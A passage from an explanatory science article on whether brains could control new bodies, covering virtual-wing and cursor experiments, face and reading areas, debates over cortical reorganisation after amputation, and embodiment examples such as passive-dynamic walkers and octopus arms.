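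The change was as large for pictures of birds' wings as for the wings participants had used in the headset, so familiarity with one image can't explain it. Xiong and colleagues think this part of the cortex represents what a body part is for as well as what it looks like. Earlier studies of tools and artificial limbs had found the opposite effect, with experienced users' brains separating the device more sharply from the hand. The team suggests the results differ because tool users can see their hands at work, while the people in the headsets could not.

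Jane Aspell, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told Science News that it "nicely demonstrates how plastic the brain is" (*25 people learned to fly with virtual wings*). The researchers caution that wings had not become part of the normal representation of the body. Brain activity patterns for wings still looked more like those for tails and tools than those for limbs, and people with larger brain changes were not detectably better fliers. The coupling between the occipitotemporal region and the primary areas for moving and feeling the arms did not change. Participants flew by moving their own arms, and software translated those movements to the wings. The experiment therefore shows that people can quickly learn to use a familiar movement for a new purpose, but not that a brain can control a new limb with its own joints, muscles and nerves.

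### Neurons connected directly to a cursor

Brain-computer interfaces come closer to that test because they bypass the muscles. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues recorded dozens of neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. A program translated the neurons' activity into cursor movements, and the monkeys got a reward for moving the cursor to a target. The researchers could then change the translation, which amounts to giving the same neurons a different body to control.

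Neurons tend to fire in certain combinations. The monkeys usually adapted to a new translation within hours if they could manage it with combinations they already used, and did much worse if they could not. Suppose two neurons' firing rates always rise and fall together. A cursor that moves according to the sum of the rates is easy to control, but one that moves according to the difference will stay still until the monkey learns to fire the neurons separately.

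Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn to produce new combinations if training lasted several days and introduced the change gradually. In terms of the coin example, the existing combinations are a strong bias rather than a limit.

### Age, region and the size of the change

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Age at the change | Main region | What was new | Adaptation |
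|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newts with rotated eyes | Adult | Midbrain | Direction of every visual signal | None after months |
| Rewired ferrets | Newborn | Auditory cortex | Signals from another sense | Good, with less sharp vision |
| Chicks with quail tissue | Embryo | Midbrain and brainstem | Host of a related species | Tissue kept some quail behaviour |
| Simulated fish | Adult | Whole controller | Body of the same species | Immediate, without learning |
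| Cochlear implants | Child or adult | Auditory pathway | Much coarser signals | Good, but poor if a person born deaf gets one late |
| Third Thumb | 3 to 96 years | Probably cortex | A digit moved by the toes | Basic use within a minute |
| Monkeys with a cursor | Adult | Motor cortex | Link from neurons to movement | Hours or days |

Youth helps when nerve fibres must grow to new places, as in the ferrets, or when a sense has never worked before. Age matters much less when people can reuse skills they already have. The part of the nervous system involved also matters. Most of the successes involve the cortex, while the clearest failures involve the spinal cord, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if Byrnes is right about which parts learn from scratch.

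However, the midbrain's maps of sights and sounds can adjust to prism glasses. When Eric Knudsen fitted barn owls with prisms that shifted their view by 23 degrees, young owls adjusted their maps over several weeks, but adults hardly did. In 2002 he and Brie Linkenhoker found that adults adjusted much more if they wore a series of prisms, each a little stronger than the last. The size of each step can therefore matter as much as the animal's age or the brain region.

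The tadpoles with an extra eye and the monkeys with a cursor are the strongest evidence for body independence, because both made some use of a connection that none of their ancestors had. The ferrets mainly support the general learning claim. The fish show tolerance of variation within one body plan, and the thumb and wings show that people can operate new devices with limbs they already control. Sperry's newts count against body independence and Balaban's chicks count against the feedback claim, at least for the lower parts of the brain.

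In all these cases, most of the body stayed the same. A human brain in an octopus would lose its familiar limbs, joints, muscles and senses all at once, without the small steps that helped the adult owls.

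## Specialised brain regions and stable body maps

Surgery can make a ferret's auditory cortex process visual input, but in people who develop normally, the same brain regions take on the same functions. A patch on the underside of the brain responds mainly to faces, another nearby responds to written words, and a strip across the top maps the body in much the same order in everyone. Many critics of the general learning claim take this as evidence that evolution set these functions in advance.

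### What a module is

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its best-known meaning. A module handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, has its own place in the brain and is largely innate. Most importantly, it can't use knowledge from elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, and it still looks longer to someone who has just measured both. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on such modules but that reasoning does not, because any piece of knowledge might be relevant to a conclusion.

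Later writers loosened the definition of a module. According to *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025), Cosmides and Tooby extended the idea of modules to the whole brain, arguing that evolution can improve a separate part without disturbing the others. AI engineers often use the word for any group of units with few connections to the units around it. If a module is simply a part that specialises in one kind of task, either evolution or learning could produce it.

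### How researchers find specialised regions

The older method studies people with brain damage. After a stroke, a man known as W.J. could no longer recognise people's faces. He then took up sheep farming and learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces, as Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington reported in 1993. A man known as C.K. had the opposite problem after a head injury. He recognised faces normally but struggled to identify everyday objects. When he looked at paintings of faces made up of vegetables, he saw the faces but not the vegetables. His case is evidence against the explanation that W.J. had trouble with human faces only because they are harder to recognise than other things, so that any damage to vision affects them first.

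A pair of cases like this is called a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, because faces would have to be harder than objects for one man and easier for the other. Researchers usually conclude that the brain processes faces and objects with at least partly separate mechanisms.

That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. In 1995 David Plaut damaged two different parts of a simulated reading network. Damage to one part mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, and damage to the other mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, although neither part dealt with only one kind of word. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes a similar warning from Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s computer chip with about 3,510 transistors. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not *Space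 Invaders*, yet those transistors performed general operations that *Donkey Kong* needed and *Space Invaders* did not.

Brain imaging locates specialised regions in healthy people. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people while they looked at photographs of faces and objects. In 12 of them, a patch on the underside of the brain, now called the fusiform face area, responded more strongly to faces than to objects. It also responds more strongly to faces than to bodies, houses and scrambled faces. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* notes that its location varies little between adults. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated this region in a patient who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. He said that the doctor's face had changed into someone else's, while everything else looked the same.

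So the face area is specialised, it sits in a predictable place, and disturbing it affects the perception of faces. People often infer from facts like these that the region is innate. If the inference is sound, it should hold for any region that meets the same conditions.

### The reading area

A brain region can specialise in a task it did not evolve for, such as reading. In people who can read, a patch on the left underside of the brain responds more to written words than to other pictures. It lies in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. Damage there can leave people able to write but unable to read what they have just written. Evolution cannot have made this area for reading, because writing is only a little over 5,000 years old and very few people could read for most of that time.

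In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues confirmed the role of learning by scanning 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read and some only as adults. The better someone could read, the more strongly the area responded to words, including among those who had learned late.

Reading therefore shows that learning can produce a specialised region in a predictable place, but not that learning produced all the others. It is harder to tell whether learning produced the region for faces, because our ancestors looked at faces for millions of years and evolution could have shaped it.

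### Faces in infancy

Early scans suggested that the face area develops slowly. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) tested six infants for regions that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects, and found none. But in 2022 Heather Kosakowski and colleagues, using equipment designed for infants' heads, found that babies between two and nine months old already had regions that responded more strongly to faces, bodies and scenes, in the same places as adults.

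Later work mostly supports early specialisation, though studies differ on the age at which it appears. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* reports that a region behind the forehead, which responds to social information in adults, also responded more to faces in infants. This difference did not detectably grow with age. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used electrodes on the scalps of 61 infants and found responses to faces only after four months. Scalp electrodes may miss a small patch of activity that the first study's scanner could detect, so the two results need not conflict.

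Even a response at two months leaves plenty of time for learning. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day and sees a face for a quarter of that time will have seen faces for about 120 hours by then.

Scene regions provide a better test of whether brain regions need feedback from walking or crawling to specialise. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* describes scene regions in babies who could not yet move around by themselves. These regions evidently specialise without that feedback, though being carried through many rooms may help.

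### Monkeys raised without faces

In an experiment published in 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised macaque monkeys without letting them see faces, which would be unethical to do with human babies. Carers wore masks that hid their faces but not their hands or bodies. Dividers stopped the monkeys from seeing each other, although they could hear and smell the rest of the colony. The team later reported in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that scans after a year showed no face regions. Regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places, so the monkeys' vision had not simply suffered in general. When they later saw faces, their responses never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

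The experiment could mean that experience creates the face regions, or that it only maintains regions present at birth. Scans of ordinary infant monkeys favour the first explanation. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four monkeys that lived with their mothers and saw faces constantly. Their face regions emerged gradually over the first year, partly because they responded less and less to other things.

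But some interest in faces may be innate. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred to look at them. After seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen. Arcaro's monkeys, by contrast, looked more at hands than at faces. The two experiments used different species and pictures, and researchers haven't settled why the results differ.

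### Faces without sight

Studies of people born blind seem at first to contradict the monkey findings. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the same region responded more to the faces than to the other objects. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained blind adults to recognise faces that a device had turned into sounds. The region came to respond more to these sounds than to the sounds for other things.

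Both results make sense if the region needs experience of faces, but that experience doesn't have to be visual. The monkeys had normal vision but no faces to look at. The blind participants had never seen a face, but they could touch their own and had talked with other people all their lives. Their results also suggest that the region's location doesn't depend on visual input.

The face area's location could instead depend on its connections. In sighted people, it receives much of its input from the centre of gaze, which people direct at faces, while scene areas receive more from the edges. Ratan Murty and colleagues found that this arrangement can't be essential, because blind people have no centre of gaze. They suggest that long-range connections to other parts of the brain, such as those that deal with people, determine where the face area develops.

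The best direct evidence for this idea comes from research on reading. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children's brains at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the reading area would be at eight, so learning to read used connections that already existed.

Brain regions outside the cortex might also help with face recognition. Within about an hour of birth, babies turn further to follow a simple face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that an older system below the cortex directs a baby's eyes to faces, and the cortex then learns from what the baby sees. This fits Byrnes's division between a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. On this middle position, early connections and a bias in attention make a face area very likely to develop in a particular place,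 so evolution doesn't have to build one.

The middle position is compatible with the general learning claim, since one learning process could produce face, scene and reading areas from different connections. It fits less well with body independence, because a bias towards two eyes above a mouth would help a learner only among animals with faces like that.

### Specialisation in trained networks

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether specialisation arises without a built-in division of labour. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained an image-recognition network to identify both individual faces and kinds of object, without assigning any part of it to either task. They then removed the units that mattered most for faces, which damaged face recognition much more than object recognition. Removing the units that mattered most for objects had the reverse effect, so the network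 showed a double dissociation.

The separation increased in the later layers. Networks trained on only one of the tasks did badly on the other, which suggests that separating them helps because the features that distinguish two people's faces are of little use for distinguishing a chair from a table. The degree of separation varied for other categories.

Even a network that has never seen a face can respond selectively to faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture that contained a face from a network's training set. Some units still preferred faces, though less exclusively than usual, and the network could classify faces about as well as a normally trained one. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes face-selective units in networks with random weights. So a unit's preference for faces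 need not come from evolution or experience of faces. These networks have many units and a layered design suited to images, so some random combinations of simple features will respond more to faces than to other pictures.

The monkeys in Arcaro's experiment had visual systems with far more cells but no detectable face regions. One likely reason is that a brain scan can detect a preference only if many neurons that share it sit close together. In most artificial networks, units have no physical position, so researchers can count the units that share a preference without needing them to be clustered. In 2022 Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut gave units positions on a sheet and penalised long connections. After the network was trained on faces, objects and scenes, units with similar preferences formed clusters, much as neurons do in the brain.

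Specialised parts also appear in large language models. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models using a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of meaningless words. Switching off the units that responded most to sentences severely damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not.

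Similar tests for reasoning and for understanding other people found specialised units in some models but not in others. Human brains are much more alike in this respect. People share a body plan, early wiring and many experiences, and any of these could explain the similarity.

Mixture-of-experts language models divide the work more explicitly. A small network called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". Seol objects that this is a weak kind of specialisation because all the experts have the same structure. But that shared structure makes the example useful for the question of innateness, because it shows how identical parts can come to do different jobs.

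Suppose two experts in a model start with random weights and get 51 and 49 per cent of some task right. If the router usually sends the task to whichever does better, and only the chosen expert learns from the result, the first will get most of the practice and the gap will widen. A small initial advantage in a brain region's connections could have the same effect. Chance decides which expert gets the task in the model, but early connections in the brain could give the advantage to the same region in everyone.

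These experiments show that a specialised brain region is not necessarily innate. Learning can also produce selective responses, specific deficits after damage and even a consistent location. But Dobs and her colleagues trained their network on millions of labelled pictures, which no infant receives, so their result shows that a general learner could develop a face module, not that children develop one in the same way. The monkey experiments are better evidence that face regions depend on experience.

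### How different cortical areas are

Critics can also argue from anatomy. If areas of cortex have different structures, they might have different built-in jobs after all.

In 2014, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean doubted that the cortex repeats one basic circuit and suggested that it contains a varied set of reusable building blocks. They compared it to a kind of computer chip whose components engineers can connect in different ways for different purposes. They also pointed out that artificial networks with a uniform design had made little progress in reasoning or in understanding language, but this argument is now outdated. Researchers have since made a great deal of progress in both with the transformer, which consists mainly of one kind of repeated block.

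Seol makes a newer case that areas of the cortex differ. He points to a century of maps, starting with Korbinian Brodmann's in 1909, that divide the cortex into areas by the size, density and layering of their cells. Most of the cortex has six layers. In the primary visual area, the fourth layer, which receives signals from the thalamus, is especially thick. An area that processes motion has thicker fifth and sixth layers, which send signals to other parts of the brain. Seol argues that such differences suit each area to its function, and that AI engineers are wrong to use the transformer for everything. As evidence, he notes that convolutional networks learned to recognise images from far less data than transformers later needed.

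He concedes in his preprint that anatomy alone doesn't reveal what an area computes. It also doesn't reveal how an area learns, since an engineer can make one layer of a network much wider than another and still train both by backpropagation. Some of the differences between areas in an adult's cortex may even result from their inputs. For example, monkeys that lose their eyes before birth grow a much smaller primary visual area.

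In 2015, Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd concluded that the main classes of cortical neuron, and the typical connections among them, are very similar across areas, with modifications in each. They compared cortical areas to body parts that develop from a common plan, such as arms and legs. The similarity supports a weaker version of Mountcastle's hypothesis and is consistent with one learning process throughout the cortex.

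### When a map only seems to move

The best-known evidence that brain areas can change function in adults comes from the body map in the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip that receives signals from the skin and muscles. Each finger has its own patch, next to those of neighbouring fingers, and the patch for the lips lies next to the area for the hand. In 1984 Michael Merzenich and colleagues reported that after a monkey lost a finger, that finger's patch began to respond to the fingers on either side.

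Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that scientists have misread this result and many others. They count a change as reorganisation only if a brain area receives a new kind of input, processes it in a way that it could not before, and affects behaviour by doing so. Strengthening an existing connection doesn't count.

Part of the problem is how researchers draw the maps. They touch each finger, record how strongly a patch of cortex responds, and assign the patch to the finger that triggers the strongest response. The invented figures below show what can go wrong.

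| Finger touched | Response before amputation | Response after losing the middle finger |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 10 | Nothing to touch |
| Ring | 3 | 3 |
| Patch assigned to | Middle finger | Index finger |

An experiment on people confirmed that the map can change even though the patch responds to the index finger exactly as before. When researchers used an anaesthetic to block the nerves of the index finger, the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over its patch. The same apparent takeover appeared when the researchers reanalysed scans from before the block and left out the index finger.

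After some injuries, neurons do respond more to neighbouring body parts than they did before. Makin and Krakauer say that these neurons were already receiving weak signals from those parts, and that these signals have more effect once the main input is lost. In monkeys, much of the change appears immediately after a nerve is cut, before new fibres could have grown.

They explain a classic experiment on kittens in a similar way. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the neurons in the primary visual area responded only to the other eye. It looked as if the open eye had taken over the covered eye's neurons, but in normal cats most of these neurons already respond to both eyes.

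Their evidence from deaf cats is more interesting because it separates an area's input from its function. Cats deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their view. Researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally helps to locate sounds, which temporarily stopped it working. The deaf cats lost their advantage, while the hearing cats' vision didn't change. Cooling the primary auditory area had no effect on vision in either group. In the deaf cats, the area for locating sounds seems to have kept its role in locating things but used signals from the eyes.

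Makin and Krakauer conclude that even a young cortex can't take on entirely new functions, which goes further than the evidence. They dismiss the rewired ferrets partly because the animals only had to detect a light, but the rewired hamsters used their auditory cortex to tell visual patterns apart. Their conclusion could still hold if the auditory and visual cortex perform the same general operation on whatever input they receive, but that is close to the uniform cortex hypothesis.

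Their argument also weakens the general learning claim less than it may appear to. They accept that Hebbian learning and other ordinary kinds of plasticity operate in the cortex throughout life, but deny that these processes can turn any area into any other. So they mainly oppose the idea of a cortex with no fixed structure.

### Scans before and after an amputation

The strongest claim for reorganisation came from a 1991 study by Tim Pons and colleagues of monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm many years earlier. The arm's part of the map now responded to touches on the face. Pons's team called this "massive cortical reorganization". Edward Taub, who worked on the experiment, and his co-authors recall in *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* that researchers had thought such changes could extend only about 2 millimetres, but these extended 10 to 14.

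Later experiments located much of the change outside the cortex. Signals from the face and the arm pass through separate parts of the brainstem. When researchers switched off the arm's part of the brainstem in similar monkeys, the hand area stopped responding to the face, but switching off the cortex's face area didn't have that effect. Signals from the face were evidently leaking into the arm's pathway below the cortex and reaching the hand area by its usual route. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* also points out that the responses were much weaker than those in the normal face area.

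Human studies had another weakness, because they compared amputees with other people and so couldn't show what an amputee's map had looked like before the operation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, solved this by scanning people who were about to lose an arm for medical reasons, then scanning them again afterwards. Over seven years they approached 18 candidates and completed the study with three. They scanned each person twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. One person returned a year and a half after the operation, and another returned five years after it.

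In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which all three could still feel. When they tried, the remaining muscles of the arm contracted, and the brain's primary areas for movement and touch were more active than when they only imagined the movement.

To see whether a map had moved, the team divided the strip of cortex into 49 segments and calculated the centre of the activity:

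centre = Σ(i × aᵢ) / Σaᵢ

Here i is a segment's number and aᵢ is the activity in it. If segments 20, 21 and 22 have activities of 1, 2 and 1, the centre is 84/4 = 21. If the activity spreads into segment 23 with a strength of 1, the centre moves to 107/5 = 21.4. If the lips took over the hand's area, their centre would therefore move towards the hand. After six months, the centres for the hand, the fingers and the lips had moved no more than in 16 people with both arms.

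The team also trained a program to tell which of two fingers a person was moving, using only scans from before the amputation. They then tested it on attempted movements of the missing fingers. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two of the participants, and 67 per cent for the third, five years after surgery, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The third participant had already had trouble moving the fingers before the operation. Some analyses suggested that the maps had changed a little, with the missing fingers becoming slightly harder to tell apart than those of the other hand. But Schone and colleagues also found similar maps in 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier.

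### The defence of large-scale plasticity

Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, raised three objections in an interview for *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025). He pointed out that the monkey experiments used touch while the human study used movement, and that a map driven by commands to move might stay stable even if a map driven by touch changed. The participants' injured arms might also have lost some sensation before the first scan, so part of the change could already have happened. Finally, he thinks it counts as reorganisation when hidden connections start to have an effect.

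Makin, who led the study, replied that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so the scans would have shown any spread of the lip area into the hand area. This answers the objection well for the lips but not for the missing hand, which nobody can touch. Evidence about the hand comes from another patient, a man paralysed in all four limbs, who felt touches only on his hand when researchers electrically stimulated the hand area of his brain. Godde's last objection is mostly about the meaning of "reorganisation", because both sides agree that hidden connections can become more effective.

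Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, a neurophysiologist in Toledo, raised the possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025) that the nerve cells that served the arm, which survive amputation, go on sending signals to the hand area. He expects more reorganisation after a spinal cord injury, which can cut those signals off completely. He says that surgeons had connected the participants' cut nerves to other muscles, but Schone and colleagues report that only one of the three had this surgery. His broader point still holds because cut nerves can remain active without it.

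Other evidence for reorganisation comes from sensations in missing limbs. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, 42.1 per cent of people who had lost an arm or hand felt such sensations when an experimenter brushed their face with a cotton bud. But suggestion can easily influence these reports. Makin and Krakauer cite better-controlled experiments in which amputees had these sensations no more often in the missing hand than in the other hand.

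Some researchers believe that reorganisation also causes the pain many amputees feel in the missing limb. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found no relation between this pain and changes in the map. However, *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026) describes two amputees with unusually large motor maps for the remaining part of the limb. After treatment with magnetic pulses, the maps became more normal and the pain decreased. Two people are too few to show that one change caused the other.

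Taub's defence of plasticity rests on what patients can learn to do. In *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014) describe how monkeys stopped using an arm that had lost all sensation but could be trained to use it again. Taub developed this into a treatment for stroke in which patients practise intensively with the weaker arm while a mitt restrains the other. Patients do recover, but their recovery may not depend on moving the borders of a map. In experiments by Randolph Nudo and colleagues, monkeys recovered the skilled use of a hand after small strokes in the motor cortex. The area for the fingers expanded in monkeys that were trained and shrank in those that were not. The untrained monkeys took longer to recover but ended up about as skilful.

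Maps may move more when there is something new to learn. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* followed paralysed patients whose surgeons had used an elbow muscle to restore their grip. As the patients learned to grip with it over several months, the muscle's place in the motor map seemed to move towards the hand area. The study had very few patients and presents the shift as tentative. But an amputee gains little by giving the lips more cortex, since the lips already work well. A stable map after amputation therefore doesn't show how the cortex would respond if a person needed it for a new limb.

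It doesn't show that the map is innate either. All three of Schone's participants had used their hands for decades before losing one, and long experience could have fixed the map in place.

### Limbs that were never there

People born without a limb provide a better test, because they have never had sensations from it. In 1997 Ronald Melzack and colleagues published a study of 125 people who were born without a limb or had lost one before the age of six. About a fifth of those born without a limb reported feeling a phantom limb, compared with half of those who had lost a limb.

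Three years later Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman, A.Z., who was born without forearms or legs but had felt them for as long as she could remember. When she moved her phantom hands in a scanner, areas involved in planning movement became active, but the primary areas for movement and touch did not. Magnetic stimulation of those primary areas still gave her sensations in her missing fingers.

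One explanation is that her brain developed with a plan of the normal human body, which would count against body independence. Another is that she learned what hands are like by watching other people use theirs. Watching may well be enough to form a vivid idea of a hand, and this explanation fits the lack of activity in her primary areas, but it less easily explains why stimulating those areas produced feelings in particular fingers. In Melzack's study, four-fifths of the people born without a limb reported no phantom, so an innate plan, if there is one, doesn't usually produce a phantom.

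The hand area also develops differently in people who never had the hand. In 2017 Avital Hahamy, Makin and colleagues scanned people born with one hand while they moved other parts of the body. The area for the missing hand responded to several of the parts they used in its place, including the feet, the lips and the remaining part of the arm. This response is much weaker in adults who lose a hand. The cause might be years of practice from infancy, or weak connections that persisted because there was no hand. Scanning babies born without a hand, before they learn to hold things with their feet or mouths, could help distinguish between these explanations.

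## Bodies that do part of the work

A child born with one hand gets different signals and practice from other children, so it isn't surprising that the child's brain develops differently. Many philosophers and roboticists think bodies matter in deeper ways. They make three claims under the name of embodiment, and these claims conflict with the plug-in brain picture to different degrees.

### Three claims about embodiment

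The mildest claim is that the body supplies the data for learning. Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system needs sensors and motors to connect it with the physical world, because "the world is its own best model". A body also organises the data. Someone who turns a cup sees its outline change at the same moment as they feel its edge move. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) describes how the body's shape and movements create such regularities in sensory signals, making the signals easier for a brain or controller to process.

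In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on pairs of kittens that spent most of their time in the dark. For up to three hours a day, one kitten walked inside a striped drum and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had been pulled did neither until they had spent two days moving freely in the light.

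This claim is consistent with the plug-in brain picture, in which a learner already depends on feedback from its own actions. But it suggests that a learner without a body will miss something.

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2007), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard defend the bolder claim that the body's mechanics do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. Soft fingertips, for example, mould themselves around an object, so the brain doesn't have to work out its exact shape. If most of an ability comes from the body's construction, learning doesn't explain it, which counts against the general learning claim. This is less of a problem for body independence, because a learner that starts with no assumptions about its body can still benefit from a helpful one. But some bodies will probably be much harder for such a learner to control than others.

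A more radical claim is that the body is part of the thinking itself. Andy Clark argues that counting on your fingers or gesturing while you solve a problem can be part of the process of thinking. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a creature's way of sensing and acting helps determine what its world is like, and that its mind does not build an inner copy of a ready-made world. One of their examples is that pigeons, which have more types of colour receptor than people, may see colours that people can't imagine.

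This claim is the most direct challenge to body independence. In the plug-in brain picture, a learner can stay the same while its body changes. If bodily activity is part of thinking, changing the body also partly changes the learner. Clark's version is easier to reconcile with the picture, since a different body part or a device might do the same job as the fingers.

### Walking down a slope

The best evidence for the claim about mechanics comes from machines that walk without a controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine inspired by a toy that waddles down a ramp by itself. Once started by hand at the top of a shallow slope, the machine settled into a steady walk within a few steps. Apart from an arrangement to stop the swinging foot catching on the ground, it relied only on gravity and inertia.

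McGeer explained the machine by starting with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim. As it rolls on its spokes, it loses energy whenever a new spoke hits the ground. It soon stops on level ground, but on a slope it also gains energy by moving downhill, and it settles at the speed where gains and losses balance.

Suppose nearly all the wheel's mass is at the hub and neighbouring spokes are 0.6 radians (34 degrees) apart, which matches a typical human stride. Each impact then leaves the wheel with cos 0.6, or about 83 per cent, of its speed, and therefore about 68 per cent of its energy. If g is the energy it gains from the slope in each step, its energy just after one impact determines its energy just after the next:

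E(next) = 0.68 × (E + g)

The energy stays the same from step to step when E is about 2.1g. If a push adds energy, 68 per cent of the extra remains after one step, 46 per cent after two and less than 10 per cent after six. The wheel's collisions with the ground correct its speed, whereas the simulated knifefish needed sensors and commands to correct their movements.

Rolling on spokes wastes a lot of energy, so McGeer imagined cutting a wheel's rim halfway between the spokes and keeping only two spokes, each with its piece of rim. This leaves two legs with large curved feet. The legs are joined at the hip, where most of the weight sits. While one leg rolls forward on its curved foot, the other swings like a pendulum. At the right combination of speed and stride, the swinging leg arrives just in time to take over the rolling without a jolt. In theory this walk could continue forever on level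 ground. Each step would take about 65 per cent as long as a full pendulum swing, whatever the length of the stride.

McGeer's real machine lost energy to friction and impacts, so it needed a slope. With a human-like stride, it walked at 0.46 metres a second down a 2.5 per cent gradient. His analysis showed that about 70 per cent of any small error in speed would remain after each step, close to the figure for the rimless wheel.

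People are not purely passive walkers. McGeer stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle, and found that it took about 1.4 seconds to swing back and forth. His steps took only 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so his muscles must have driven the leg much faster than it would swing by itself.

### The energy cost of walking

A passive walker can't walk far on level ground, but small motors can replace the push from gravity. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, presented three robots built in this way at Cornell, Delft and MIT. To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers use the cost of transport:

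cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance travelled)

Machine Design's *They walk like men* (2005) reports that the Cornell robot weighed about 13 kilograms and used roughly 11 watts. It walked at about 0.4 metres a second, so its cost of transport was 11 / (13 × 9.8 × 0.4), or about 0.2, the same as a walking person's. Collins and his colleagues estimated 3.2 for Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot whose motors controlled all its joints throughout each step. Asimo therefore needed about 16 times as much energy to move a given weight the same distance.

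The comparison is somewhat unfair to Asimo, which could turn, climb stairs and carry things, while the Cornell robot could only walk forwards on flat ground. Some of Asimo's extra energy use came from this versatility. Still, the passive-based robots show that a suitable body can make ordinary walking energy-efficient and easy to control.

A body's design can also make walking easy to learn. The MIT robot started without a working controller for level ground and learned to walk there in under 20 minutes by adjusting the commands to its ankles. It had a general learning procedure, but it also had a body that could already walk down a slope with its motors switched off.

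### A dead trout and an octopus's arm

*Passive propulsion in vortex wakes* (Beal, Hover and colleagues, 2006) reports that a dead trout moved upstream when placed in flowing water behind a cylinder. Water flowing past a cylinder forms swirls, or vortices, on alternate sides. The trout's flexible body bent back and forth in time with them and took enough energy from the water to overcome its own drag. The fish was too far from the cylinder for suction to have pulled it forward.

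Living trout use the same effect. *Neuromuscular control of trout swimming in a vortex street* (Liao, 2004) recorded muscle activity in trout holding position behind a cylinder. In smooth water, a wave of muscle activity passes along a trout's body towards the tail. Behind the cylinder, only muscles near the front were active. Liao suggested that the passing vortices might set the timing of the nerve circuits that generate the swimming rhythm. The living fish still needed some control, presumably to steer, which a dead trout can't do, and so stay in the right part of the wake.

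In an octopus, much of the control takes place in the arms, which contain roughly two-thirds of its about 500 million neurons. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then electrically stimulated the nerve cord inside the arm. The arm extended much as it does in an intact animal, with a bend travelling from the base towards the tip. Because the arm has no bones and can bend almost anywhere, controlling every part of it from the brain would be very complicated. For this movement, the brain may only need to choose the starting time, direction and speed.

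An octopus's arms don't act entirely on their own. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a clear maze to food they could see. The arm couldn't find the food by taste because the route passed through air, so information from the eyes must have reached the arm through the brain.

Unlike the passive walker, the octopus's arm depends on neurons, so it mainly shows that the line between brain and body can be hard to draw. A human brain transplanted into an octopus would get arms that could already perform some movements, but it would have to learn which signals trigger them.

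### Is the body computing?

Researchers often call this kind of help morphological computation. In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) define it as processes that the brain would have to perform if the body and its surroundings did not. They also show that the amount depends on what the body is doing. The trout's flexibility, for example, is much more useful in a wake than in still water.

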